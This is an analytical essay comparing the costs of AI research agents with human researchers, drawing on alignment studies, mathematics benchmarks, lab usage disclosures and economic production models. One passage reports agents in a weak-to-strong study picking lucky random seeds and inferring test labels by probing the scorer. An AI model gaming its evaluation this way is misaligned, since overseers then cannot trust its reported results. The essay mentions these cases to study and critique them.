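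Cunningham and Shetty's summary reports these gains without the number of attempts or their cost. For AlphaEvolve, the cost may hardly matter. A company that spends $10 billion a year on computing would save $70 million a year from a 0.7% gain, so each day of delay would cost it $190,000, the same as 160 days of a researcher's time. It should use agents or researchers, whichever would finish first, even at many times the price. For a laboratory that spends $1 million a year, the same gain is worth only $7,000 a year, so the cost of finding it matters a great deal.

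The cost matters more for TTT-Discover, and it should include the processor time for training the model as well as the tokens. The human cost is also hard to estimate, because the best human kernel was the winner among many people's entries.

Anthropic has reported a result with a clearer human benchmark, a test in which Claude has made code that trains a language model run about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup, which would cost $600 to $1,200 in wages. If each further fourfold speedup took as long, a person would reach 52-fold in 11 to 23 hours, for $1,700 to $3,400. Later speedups are probably harder, and a person might never get that far.

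An agent that cost less than $600 would therefore be better value on this task, while one that cost $10,000 might not be. The speedup figures alone are not enough to tell which applies. A cost comparison also needs the agent's token and processor costs, the number of runs, and preferably how much the agent had spent when it reached a fourfold speedup, since that is the only point where the human cost is known.

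### Nine agents and two researchers

Two of Anthropic's alignment studies give a cost per hour of agent work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. This stands in for people supervising AI systems that outperform them. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than the weaker one, and 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct labels.

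Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour, which Anthropic says covers both tokens and model training.

At $150 an hour, two people working seven eight-hour days would cost $16,800, excluding processor time. The study is therefore close to an equal-cost comparison, and the agents outperformed the researchers by a wide margin. But the agents could try anything, while the researchers were adapting published methods. The agents also started with code that the researchers had spent time writing.

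Some of the lead may come from how the agents used the scoring system, which they could query without limit. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the luckiest one and used it to train the next generation. Agents also worked out the correct labels of the test examples they were least sure about by changing one answer at a time and watching the score. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' methods on new datasets. In their own such tests, the best method worked on both mathematics and coding data, while another worked only on mathematics.

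Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production systems. It improved the result by half a percentage point, within the noise. They suspect that they adapted the method badly. Still, a laboratory deciding whether to repeat the campaign would want to know whether spending $18,000 would improve its own models or only the small ones in the experiment.

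The $18,000 covers only the winning team. People had given each of its nine agents a different research direction. A second team of nine had no assigned directions, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. If it cost as much as the first, the two together cost $36,000, and the many development runs that Wen and colleagues mention would add to that. An expert can write nine vague directions very quickly, so the human contribution to this result may have taken little time even though it was important. Wen and colleagues also spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent devising their own.

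### Ideas from 28 researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception and flattery. For each one, five Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, training small models and scoring them on safety benchmarks. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the behaviours, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven behaviours, after an average of 6.4 hours.

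An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. The $4 covers only inference, so it is not comparable with the $22 in the earlier study. If each agent also used a $3-an-hour processor continuously, a team of five would cost $35 an hour and would overtake the best human proposal for about $220. The human proposals for each behaviour would cost $5,100 on average if every proposal took the full eight hours. Other agents reviewed the literature and monitored the code, but they would need to have cost thousands of dollars per behaviour to cancel out the difference.

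The researchers never saw how their ideas performed, while each team of agents scored roughly 150 methods, so Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison. The lack of feedback matters less when budgets are equal. A full 48-hour campaign by five agents would cost about $1,700 at the rates above, enough to pay a researcher for 11 hours. After eight hours on the first proposal, the researcher would have three left for revisions. People could make much better use of feedback with a larger budget, but the study can't show how much better.

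The published comparison also overstates how much better the agents' ideas were than the humans'. Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the safety gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. But the corresponding chart in the paper appears to compare the agents' best methods with the average human idea. Another chart suggests that the best human idea closed at least half of the gap.

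Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that picking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' result. They therefore tested some of the methods in simulated conversations that the agents had not optimized for. On deception, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the agents' rankings scored 5.4 and the winning method scored 5.7. On prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in its input, the mid-ranked method improved the score by 6.2 points and the winner improved it by 6.6. A shorter campaign might have achieved most of the safety improvement for less money, although this evidence comes from only four methods for each of two behaviours.

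Thirty agent runs that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 that began without one, so up to $1,200 of expert time per idea produced no measurable improvement. This seems to conflict with the earlier study, where assigned directions helped. In one test, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave each of five agents a different human idea. Teams with different ideas tried a wider range of methods at first than teams that shared one idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts. By the second half of the run, the agents mostly used one kind of method. Diverse starting points may help only if something keeps the agents from abandoning them.

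People contributed more by choosing the benchmarks. When a team optimized its methods against a single prompt-injection benchmark, the winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third. The $4 an hour does not include the work of choosing and validating a better set of benchmarks. Researchers would also need these benchmarks to test their own ideas, so a fair comparison should include the cost of this work for both sides.

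The inference cost is an even poorer measure of total cost when experiments are expensive. In a preliminary test, the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 devised training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. It tried over 50 solutions in about 60 hours and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. At $4 an hour, 60 hours of tokens would cost $240 per agent, but training and testing a frontier model 50 times probably costs far more.

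### Open problems at $300 each

A public mathematics test shows how much the price of a success depends on which attempts the evaluator counts. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models 68 open conjectures, most of them from the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Bloom chose conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

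Only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any. It solved two, for $218 and $247. Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups, and brought the total to five.

| What is counted | Spending | Solved | Cost per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheapest single success | $47 | 1 | $47 |
| Astra's official run, at $300 an attempt | about $20,000 | 2 | about $10,000 |
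| Astra's official run, as actually billed | about $37,000 | 3 | about $12,000 |
| Official runs of all five models | about $102,000 | 2 | about $51,000 |
| All of Astra's attempts | over $220,000 | 5 | over $44,000 |

The third row differs from the second because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom used those of an older model, which were about half as high. Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572. Astra also solved a third conjecture for $405, but they excluded this result from the official score because it exceeded the limit. The fourth row is what a buyer would have paid without knowing which model to choose.

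Adamczewski and Bloom cite the $10,000 figure and suggest it may be modest for solving an important open problem. But the extra attempts cost more than $180,000 and solved only two more conjectures, so each additional solution cost over $90,000. Astra solved its two easiest conjectures in all ten of its attempts at them. It made 172 attempts at 56 of the others without solving any. Reporting only the $47 success would give a price almost a thousand times lower than the average across all attempts.

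The test has no human comparison. At $150 an hour, $10,000 would pay for 67 hours of a mathematician's time, and $44,000 would pay for about seven weeks. Few mathematicians could count on solving one of these problems in seven weeks, since most have had a lot of attention and one dates from 1931. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi), the statistician Nate Silver asks what mathematicians would achieve with the same resources and strong incentives. The post's only answer is a guess that more money would not speed them up much in the short term. It also calls $2,000 a fantastic price for a mathematical result but warns that the full cost includes any failed attempts.

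Astra's failures do not mean that the other conjectures were beyond AI. People and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October 2026, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. Those solutions can't be used to extend the cost curve unless OpenAI discloses what it spent, including on the problems it failed to solve. Epoch AI complained in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that AI companies had disclosed little about how they obtained such results.

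Requiring Lean proofs also raises the agents' costs. A solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because it had to include a result that the Lean library lacked. Some of Astra's failures may have been correct arguments that it couldn't afford to formalize. In return, nobody has to pay an expert to check the proofs, although mathematicians still have to work out what is new in them.

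### Finished papers that experts rejected

Most AI research has no equivalent of Lean, and an agent can cheaply produce a finished paper that no conference would accept. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an Opus 4.8 agent with six days, $3,000 for model calls and separate credit for processors. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results and clearly rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

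The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those of the original authors. But they tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as real findings. A laboratory that believed such a result might drop a good idea, and that mistake could cost far more than the agent did. A second test on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness, showed similar problems.

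Each agent spent under $1,500 on model calls, less than half its allowance. The original authors worked for months, and three months of one researcher's time would cost about $75,000. However, the cost-of-pass (the cost of an attempt divided by its success rate) is infinite if the agents never succeed. Two days of an expert's time for reviewing also cost $2,400, more than the agent's model calls.

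Two rejections are too few to show that using agents wastes money. If an attempt costs $1,500, its review costs $2,400, and doing the work without an agent costs $75,000, an agent would break even by succeeding only about 5% of the time. Even an agent that succeeded 20% of the time would fail twice in a row 64% of the time. The agents also repeated the same mistakes across runs, which is stronger evidence against them because it suggests that more attempts wouldn't help much.

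A laboratory might avoid some of the cost of expert review by using AI reviewers to discard bad papers first. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, never had one accepted and mostly responded by adding caveats. The AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. This approach depends on AI reviewers also recognizing good papers, which the experiment couldn't test because none of its papers were good.

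The original authors knew that an agent had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues accept this risk because blind peer review has a worse problem, which is that acceptance depends heavily on luck. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. If a weak paper has a 5% chance of getting in by luck, a developer who submits 20 has a 64% chance of at least one acceptance. The developer can then announce the acceptance without mentioning the other submissions.

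### How omissions add up

Adamczewski and Bloom list similar complaints from the mathematician Terence Tao. He says developers announce successes but not failures, often leave out what they spent, and seldom make clear how much people guided the AI. The effects of these omissions multiply. Suppose a laboratory runs ten campaigns, spending $5,000 on tokens and processor time for each, and two produce a useful result. A researcher also spends 20 hours steering the agent and 10 hours checking its work in each campaign, which adds $4,500 per campaign. Researchers working without agents would spend $30,000 per useful result.

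| What the report counts | Tokens and processors only | With researchers' time |
|---|---|---|
| One successful campaign | $5,000 | $9,500 |
| All ten campaigns, per success | $25,000 | $47,500 |

The laboratory could truthfully report that an agent did $30,000 of research for $5,000. The agent would still look cheaper after correcting for only the failures or only the researchers' time, but correcting for both shows that the laboratory lost money.

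The human figure should also include abandoned projects, which the cost of a published paper leaves out. If half of researchers' projects succeeded and the $30,000 covered only those, the full human cost would be $60,000 and the agents would again be cheaper.

Steering is harder to price than failure because its value has little to do with how long it takes. Karpathy's instruction to look at the speedrun was one line long, and a warning just as short could save an agent days of wasted work. A report should therefore include the instructions as well as the hours people spent on them, and list any code or earlier results the agent started with. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether another laboratory would get the same result for the same money.

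Some claims about savings come with far less information than this. Kirgis and colleagues note that in July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. GPT-5.6 Sol's 81-page system card did not mention this work. Several weeks of a researcher's time would be worth tens of thousands of dollars, but the net saving depends on what the agent cost and how the researchers estimated the time they would have needed without it.

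To support a cost comparison, a developer should record the problems and budgets before a campaign starts, then report every run, including those that crashed or made no progress. The report should list the costs of tokens, processor time and people's time separately, with the prices used for each. It should also say how many times the agent could see its score and how it did on a fresh test after it had finished. It should give the same details for the human researchers, especially their hours, access to feedback and abandoned attempts. If the result is a paper or an idea, the report should say who accepted it and how many others they rejected.

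Much of this information already exists in the logs that agents produce as they work. However, Ding and colleagues found that 83% of the 24 research systems they examined had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. An outsider can use the code to run a new campaign at their own expense, but full records would show how many attempts the original campaign took.

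## Economic models and laboratory data: when replacing researcher time pays

A laboratory can see its own failed runs and unpublished bills, so it has most of the information that outside readers lack. It still has to decide whether to spend each additional dollar on researchers' time, agent inference or experiment compute. These choices affect one another because researchers and agents both need experiments to test their ideas.

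Let R be the amount of research a laboratory gets from L hours of researcher time, K units of inference and E processor-hours of experiments, at prices w, p and r. It gets the most from a fixed budget when another dollar buys the same amount of research from each:

(∂R/∂L) / w = (∂R/∂K) / p = (∂R/∂E) / r

If a dollar of inference buys more research than a dollar of researcher time, a laboratory should move money from researchers to agents. The two returns will usually become equal before the laboratory has replaced all its researchers, because it gives agents their most suitable work first.

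In their paper on recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up the development of better AI), Cunningham and colleagues state this rule in a form that a laboratory can check against its accounts. At the best allocation, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity, the percentage gain in research from 1% more of that input. Suppose the elasticities are 0.3 for researchers, 0.2 for inference and 0.5 for experiments, but the laboratory spends 40%, 10% and 50% of its budget on them. To reach the best allocation, it would cut spending on researchers by a quarter and double spending on inference. Even this large reallocation would yield only about 5% more research for the same money, assuming the elasticities don't change.

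The elasticities are hard to measure, and a laboratory's budget reflects only what its managers believe about them. The rule also assumes that the laboratory can turn saved researcher time into money. Most researchers are on salaries, so an agent that saves a researcher ten hours gains the laboratory nothing unless the researcher does something useful with the time or the laboratory hires fewer people.

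### Charging agents for processors

A laboratory that can't get more processors should charge each project for the value of the work its processors would otherwise do. Suppose a researcher needs $6,000 of working time and 200 processor-hours to solve a problem, while an agent needs $1,000 of tokens and 1,500 processor-hours. Renting a processor costs $3 an hour, but the next team in the queue would produce $9 of value with each hour.

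| Charge per processor-hour | Researcher | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | $6,600 | $5,500 |
| $9 | $7,800 | $14,500 |

The agent is cheaper only if the charge for processor time is below about $3.85. The comparison slightly understates the agent's cost, because its model also runs on processors and its tokens should cost more when processors are scarce. A laboratory could find the right charge by giving each team a budget and letting teams bid for processor time. It should apply the same charge to researchers' own experiments.

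OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its researchers use agents, shows how quickly staff can find other uses for processors. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted where staff could run its Astra model. Over the following week, the processors allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. If an agent at OpenAI weren't using a processor, staff would therefore probably use it for something else. But the figures don't measure the value of that other work, and a team's second choice of experiment may be much less valuable than its first.

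### What cheaper tokens save

Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most of METR's NanoGPT runs. In a $10,000 run with 80% spent on experiments, a tenfold fall in token prices would cut the token bill from $2,000 to $200 and the total by 18%. Even free tokens would save only 20%, the same as running a quarter fewer experiments.

Cheaper tokens help more if the agent can use them to avoid experiments. Suppose it could halve its experiments by thinking three times as long. At the original token price, the run would still cost $10,000, with $6,000 spent on tokens and $4,000 on experiments. After a tenfold price cut, the tokens would cost $600 and the whole run $4,600, a saving of 54%.

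### Can labour replace compute?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with a standard economic formula called a constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function. In its usual form, with L now covering thinking by people or AI, it is:

R = [a · L^ρ + (1 − a) · E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a is the weight on labour, and ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1 / (1 − ρ). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, a cost-minimizing laboratory uses σ% more compute per unit of labour.

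When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a laboratory with a fixed number of processors can keep making progress by adding agents. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the extra agents soon have too few experiments to learn from. For example, if σ is 0.5 and labour accounts for a third of spending, even unlimited free labour would increase research output by only 50%.

Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of the formula to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They found that labour and compute are substitutes in the baseline version but complements in the "frontier experiments" version, which accounts for the size of the most advanced models.

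An invented example shows how the same data can support both results. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories respond by using a hundred times as much of it per researcher. Compute use per researcher has risen by the square of the price change, so σ is 2. But suppose also that only experiments near the size of the best models are useful, and that this size has grown a hundredfold too. Each researcher then runs as many useful experiments as before, even though each one costs ten times as much relative to wages. The ratio of useful experiments to researchers hasn't responded to the change in price, so σ is 0.

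The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments reliably predict results in large models, and the answer probably varies between problems. Small tests are enough for writing faster processor code but may not be for changing pretraining, so a single σ for a whole laboratory would hide where agents can most easily replace researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues consider the two estimates inconclusive and suggest ways to improve on them. A laboratory could randomly give teams different amounts of labour and compute, although this would be expensive. Varying agent labour instead of human labour would be cheaper. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

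Some models avoid the problem by leaving experiments out. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes that a developer divides labour and compute to maximize research, but the compute in its model only runs AI workers. The paper acknowledges that the model therefore describes when AI thinking can replace human thinking, and can't show whether a shortage of experiments would hold back progress.

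### Bottlenecks inside research

Experiments are only one possible bottleneck. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, divides research into many tasks, some of which machines can do. Suppose a machine produces m units of output for each unit of machine time, which costs μ, and a researcher produces H units an hour for a wage of w. A laboratory should use the machine for a task only if its output per dollar is at least as high:

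(m · w) / (H · μ) ≥ 1

Progress depends on an average of the output from all tasks, and a parameter θ determines the kind of average. When θ is 1, it is the ordinary average, so very high output on one task makes up for low output on another. When θ is −1, it is the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the lowest outputs. With two equal tasks, even unlimited output on one would only double the harmonic mean. Amdahl's law, which describes how much a computer speeds up when one part gets faster, also uses the harmonic mean.

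Jones cites estimates from hundreds of scientific and technological fields that put θ at about −1 for the typical field. Those estimates come from differences in what people contributed, so it is uncertain how well they apply to agents. But Anthropic has met a similar bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. As Claude wrote more of the code, the people reviewing it became the constraint.

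With θ at −1, suppose that tasks accounting for a share s of spending become λ times as productive per dollar, and the laboratory redistributes its budget to make the best of this. Its rate of progress is multiplied by:

[1 − s · (1 − 1/√λ)]^(−2)

About a third of research spending in the United States and other rich countries goes on things other than labour. If all of that spending became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of the tasks it pays for, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

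In this model, cutting the price of tokens tenfold has the same effect as making AI ten times as productive at its existing tasks. The table uses Jones's formula to calculate how much more research a laboratory would get from a fixed budget. The second column assumes the laboratory can't change its mix of inputs, as in the $10,000 run.

| Inference's share of spending | Tenfold price cut, same mix | Tenfold price cut, best mix | Free tokens, best mix |
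|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 7% | 11% |
| 20% | 22% | 34% | 56% |
| 50% | 82% | 131% | 300% |

A laboratory that spends little on inference gains little from cheaper tokens even if it reorganizes its work perfectly. To gain much more, it has to find new tasks that agents can do. In one of Jones's examples, machines already do half the tasks and take a third of the spending. If AI became infinitely productive and took over a quarter of the tasks that people still do, progress would be at most 4 times as fast. If it took over 90% of them, the limit would be 225 times.

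Automating more research tasks helps only if machines are clearly cheaper than people. Jones shows that if machines cost the same as researchers for the same work, automating every remaining task leaves the rate of progress unchanged. A laboratory could therefore give agents a growing share of its work for years without saving anything.

Jones expects the largest gains in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and smaller gains in fields such as drug development that rely on experiments. AI research has plenty of both kinds of work, so an average gain for the whole field would not help a laboratory much in deciding which projects to give to agents.

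### Why a small agent budget can hide a large benefit

A laboratory's accounts can also make agents look less useful than they are. In *Expenditure on Agents*, Cunningham considers a firm that gets value V = f(x) by spending x on agents. It chooses x to maximize V − x, so it stops when another dollar of spending produces exactly one more dollar of value:

f′(x*) = 1

The elasticity of value with respect to spending is:

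ε = f′(x) · x / V

At the optimum f′ is 1, which leaves:

ε = x* / V*

The ratio of spending to value therefore equals the elasticity. If 1% more spending on agents would add 0.1% to their value, agents are worth ten times what the laboratory spends on them. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 million on agents, with an elasticity of 0.1, and $8 million on researchers, with an elasticity of 0.8. Agents and researchers each produce $10 million of value, so agents account for half of the value but only a ninth of the spending.

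This is why Cunningham warns against judging agents' importance by their share of a laboratory's spending. The earlier rule about budget shares still holds, but it concerns the effect of buying 1% more of an input, while this result concerns the value of everything the laboratory already buys.

A laboratory with a limited budget may have to stop spending while another dollar would still return $2. The value of both agents and researchers in the example would then be $20 million, and agents would still provide half of it. If the laboratory overspends on agents, the formula overstates their value, because the last dollars return less than they cost.

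The derivation also assumes that the value from agents and the value from researchers can be added together. If an agent's code is useless without a researcher's experimental design, the laboratory can't say how much of the result came from each. The value of agents' work is also usually more than the agents save. If agents do $10 million of work for $1 million, and researchers could do it for $3 million, losing the agents would cost the laboratory only $2 million.

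### What laboratories disclose

OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organization used more than $600 of tokens a day at list prices, and the person at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. At METR's wage of $150 an hour, a researcher earns $1,200 in an eight-hour day, so the median token bill is about half a researcher's daily wage, and the bill at the 90th percentile is nearly six times that wage.

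A tenth of staff used at least $7,000 a day and another 40% at least $600, so the average was at least $940. OpenAI also reports 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays, or about 25 agent-hours, for every human workday. Very roughly, an agent-hour therefore costs at least $38 at list prices. That is a quarter of the researcher's hourly wage, but much more than the $4 an hour for inference in one of Anthropic's alignment studies. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower than the list price. The $38 also excludes the cost of experiments, and only part of an agent's running time is useful work.

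Ordinary software developers use far fewer tokens than OpenAI researchers. El-Ramly (2026), in *ACEM*, cites Anthropic data showing that business customers typically spend about $13 per developer per day of use, or $150 to $250 a month. The median OpenAI researcher uses about 46 times as much per day.

OpenAI's agents still need help on longer tasks. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person 4 to 8 hours involved at least one human intervention. If each intervention took ten minutes, it would cost $25 in wages, compared with $600 to $1,200 for a person to do the whole task. Agents could easily be worth using at those costs, but OpenAI doesn't say how long interventions take or how much time staff spend on tasks that fail. It used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

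Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026. The index measures how much of the company's research is done by AI agents, but not what the agents cost. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, an agent does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude reached this level on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It did not reach AL5 in any area.

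Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to assess AI-generated work is risky. Even if the 26% is accurate, it doesn't show how much Anthropic saved, because the company may have given agents work that nobody would have paid a researcher to do.

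Anthropic also had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Running that many agents all year would cost about $1 billion at $4 an hour, or nearly $6 billion at the $22 an hour in its other alignment study, which included model training. That range is too wide to show whether the agents save money.

Outside estimates give a rough idea of the rest of the budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI's finding that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Epoch AI also estimated that researchers' salaries were around a third of the cost of developing models. If that is still true, agents that did half of researchers' work for free would cut the total cost by only about a sixth.

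| Figure | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $600 a day in tokens for the median OpenAI researcher | OpenAI's usage records | Self-reported |
| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday at OpenAI | OpenAI's usage records | Self-reported |
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research | Ratings of Anthropic's internal records | Self-reported |
| About 30,000 Anthropic agents at once | Anthropic's platform data | Self-reported |
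| 90% of OpenAI's 2024 research compute on experiments | Epoch AI's analysis | Outside estimate |
| Salaries about a third of development costs | Epoch AI's analysis | Outside estimate |
| Share of research budgets spent on agent inference | None | No data |

None of these figures has been audited. Researchers at Epoch AI have estimated some companies' spending on research compute from public filings, but the estimates don't show how much the companies spend on agents. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access to its data. The evaluators could check Anthropic's figures, but they would need to examine costs as well as the index to learn whether agents save money.

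The missing figure in the last row is changing fast. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. The current share could be anywhere from a tiny fraction to most of the total.

### Checking, and errors that escape

A growing token bill can be worthwhile if agents also catch mistakes. In *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, Herbold (2026) starts from a remark by Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, that he would be alarmed if an engineer earning $500,000 used less than $250,000 of tokens. Nvidia sells the chips that produce those tokens, so Huang has an interest in high spending. OpenAI's average token bill is at least 78% of METR's assumed wage, already above Huang's ratio of 50%.

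Herbold simulated software teams over repeated work periods. Agents could take eight roles, including writing features, fixing bugs and reviewing code. They sometimes introduced bugs, and in many of the roles they took developers' time to supervise. Any bugs left at a release reached customers, at a cost. A search program looked for the cheapest team that could keep up with the work in each of 432 scenarios, which varied in agent skill and price, the cost of bugs and project speed.

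Bugs that reached customers were the largest cost, ahead of wages and tokens. The cheapest teams spent 61% of their agent budget on finding bugs. Teams with highly capable agents were typically cheaper than teams of people alone, but less capable agents gave no consistent advantage. In most scenarios, the best team still spent more on developers than on agents.

Capability mattered more than token price because better agents needed less supervision and made fewer mistakes. Suppose a feature costs $100 in tokens and $100 in supervision and has a 5% chance of causing $10,000 of damage, for an expected cost of $700. Halving the token price would save $50. A model that cost twice as much per token but made half as many serious mistakes would save $150.

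Developers' work also changed in the cheapest teams. With the most capable and cheapest agents, developers spent about 90% of their coding time fixing bugs, while agents wrote the new features. A laboratory that counts only the time saved on writing code would overlook the extra time spent fixing bugs. It might also struggle to keep researchers who took the job to develop ideas.

These results come from a simulation, so they depend on its estimated inputs being right. Herbold studied software products, where customers eventually notice many of the bugs. A false research result can go unnoticed for longer, and other projects may build on it in the meantime, which would make checking even more valuable.

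Automated monitoring can require little human time. Anthropic's monitors analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people see only about 50 of the highest-priority cases. However, this system looks for dangerous behaviour, so it wouldn't replace a researcher who checks whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

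### Do the savings feed on themselves?

Using agents might be worth more than the immediate saving if they help build better agents. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this feedback could keep speeding up progress without more people or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

In their calculation, making training 1% more efficient raises the capability index by about 0.065 points. Historically, 1% more research effort has produced about 1% more efficiency. The loop therefore sustains itself only if a 0.065-point gain raises research effort by at least 1%, or about 15% per full point.

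Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at around 9% per point, from a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's engineers reported from Claude and a 16-point rise in the index between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Productivity would have had to rise nearly twelvefold to reach the threshold.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, since it comes from engineers' own estimates. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. Research effort also includes experiments, so engineers' productivity is only part of it.

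But the threshold is uncertain. It is based on training becoming three times as efficient each year, but the paper also cites an estimate of ten times. With the same growth in research effort, a tenfold improvement would mean that each 1% increase in effort had produced about 2.1% more efficiency. The threshold would then fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. The conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining therefore depends on which estimate of past progress is right. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calculation "very loose" and says it can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

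Cunningham and colleagues describe a second method, which uses laboratories' budgets. One point on the index is worth about as much as running 15 to 30% more copies of the model. Multiplying this by inference's share of the research budget gives the increase in research effort per point. To reach the 15% threshold, a laboratory would have to spend at least half of its budget on inference if the higher figure is right, and would fall just short even if it spent the entire budget on inference if the lower figure is right.

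A laboratory can save money with agents whether or not the loop sustains itself. The acceleration would matter more for long-term decisions, such as whether to train junior researchers whose work agents may soon do for less.

### Three thresholds

Claims that agents are "cheaper than researchers" can refer to three thresholds. The lowest is that agents are cheaper on some tasks. Suppose a laboratory has 100 tasks that each cost $10,000 with a researcher, and an agent can do 30 of them for $2,000 each. Using agents for those 30 cuts the total bill from $1 million to $760,000. This assumes the laboratory already knows which tasks suit the agent.

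The next threshold is that agents are cheaper at the margin, meaning that another dollar spent on agents produces more research than another dollar spent on researchers. In the example, this is true until the agent has done its 30 tasks. After that, more inference produces nothing, and a laboratory that wants more research should spend its $240,000 saving on people or experiments. The switching rule in the apple-picking model works the same way. Whether agents pass the threshold therefore depends on how much the laboratory already uses them, and if it has divided its budget well, another dollar will produce as much research spent on agents as on researchers.

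A manager could test whether replacing researcher time pays by moving a small part of the budget from researchers to agents and comparing the results, pricing processors at what they would be worth in other uses. The average cost of past agent work would be misleading because it includes the easy tasks agents have already finished.

The highest threshold is met when agents are cheaper at every budget. An agent-only team would then match or beat a researcher-only team however much both spent, and there would be no expenditure horizon. This is close to what Cunningham and colleagues call "R&D automatability", meaning that AI can independently make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost. To show that agents meet this threshold, an evaluator would need cost curves that extend to the largest budgets a laboratory might use, on problems that include expensive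 experiments.

Even then, a mixed team might do better. Suppose agents gain 29 points for $8,000 and 30 for $10,000, while a researcher gains 2 points for every $1,000. With $10,000, agents alone would gain 30 points and a researcher alone would gain 20. But if the gains add up, spending $8,000 on agents and $2,000 on a researcher would gain 33. The laboratory should stop paying researchers only if their last hour adds less than agents or experiments would for the same money.
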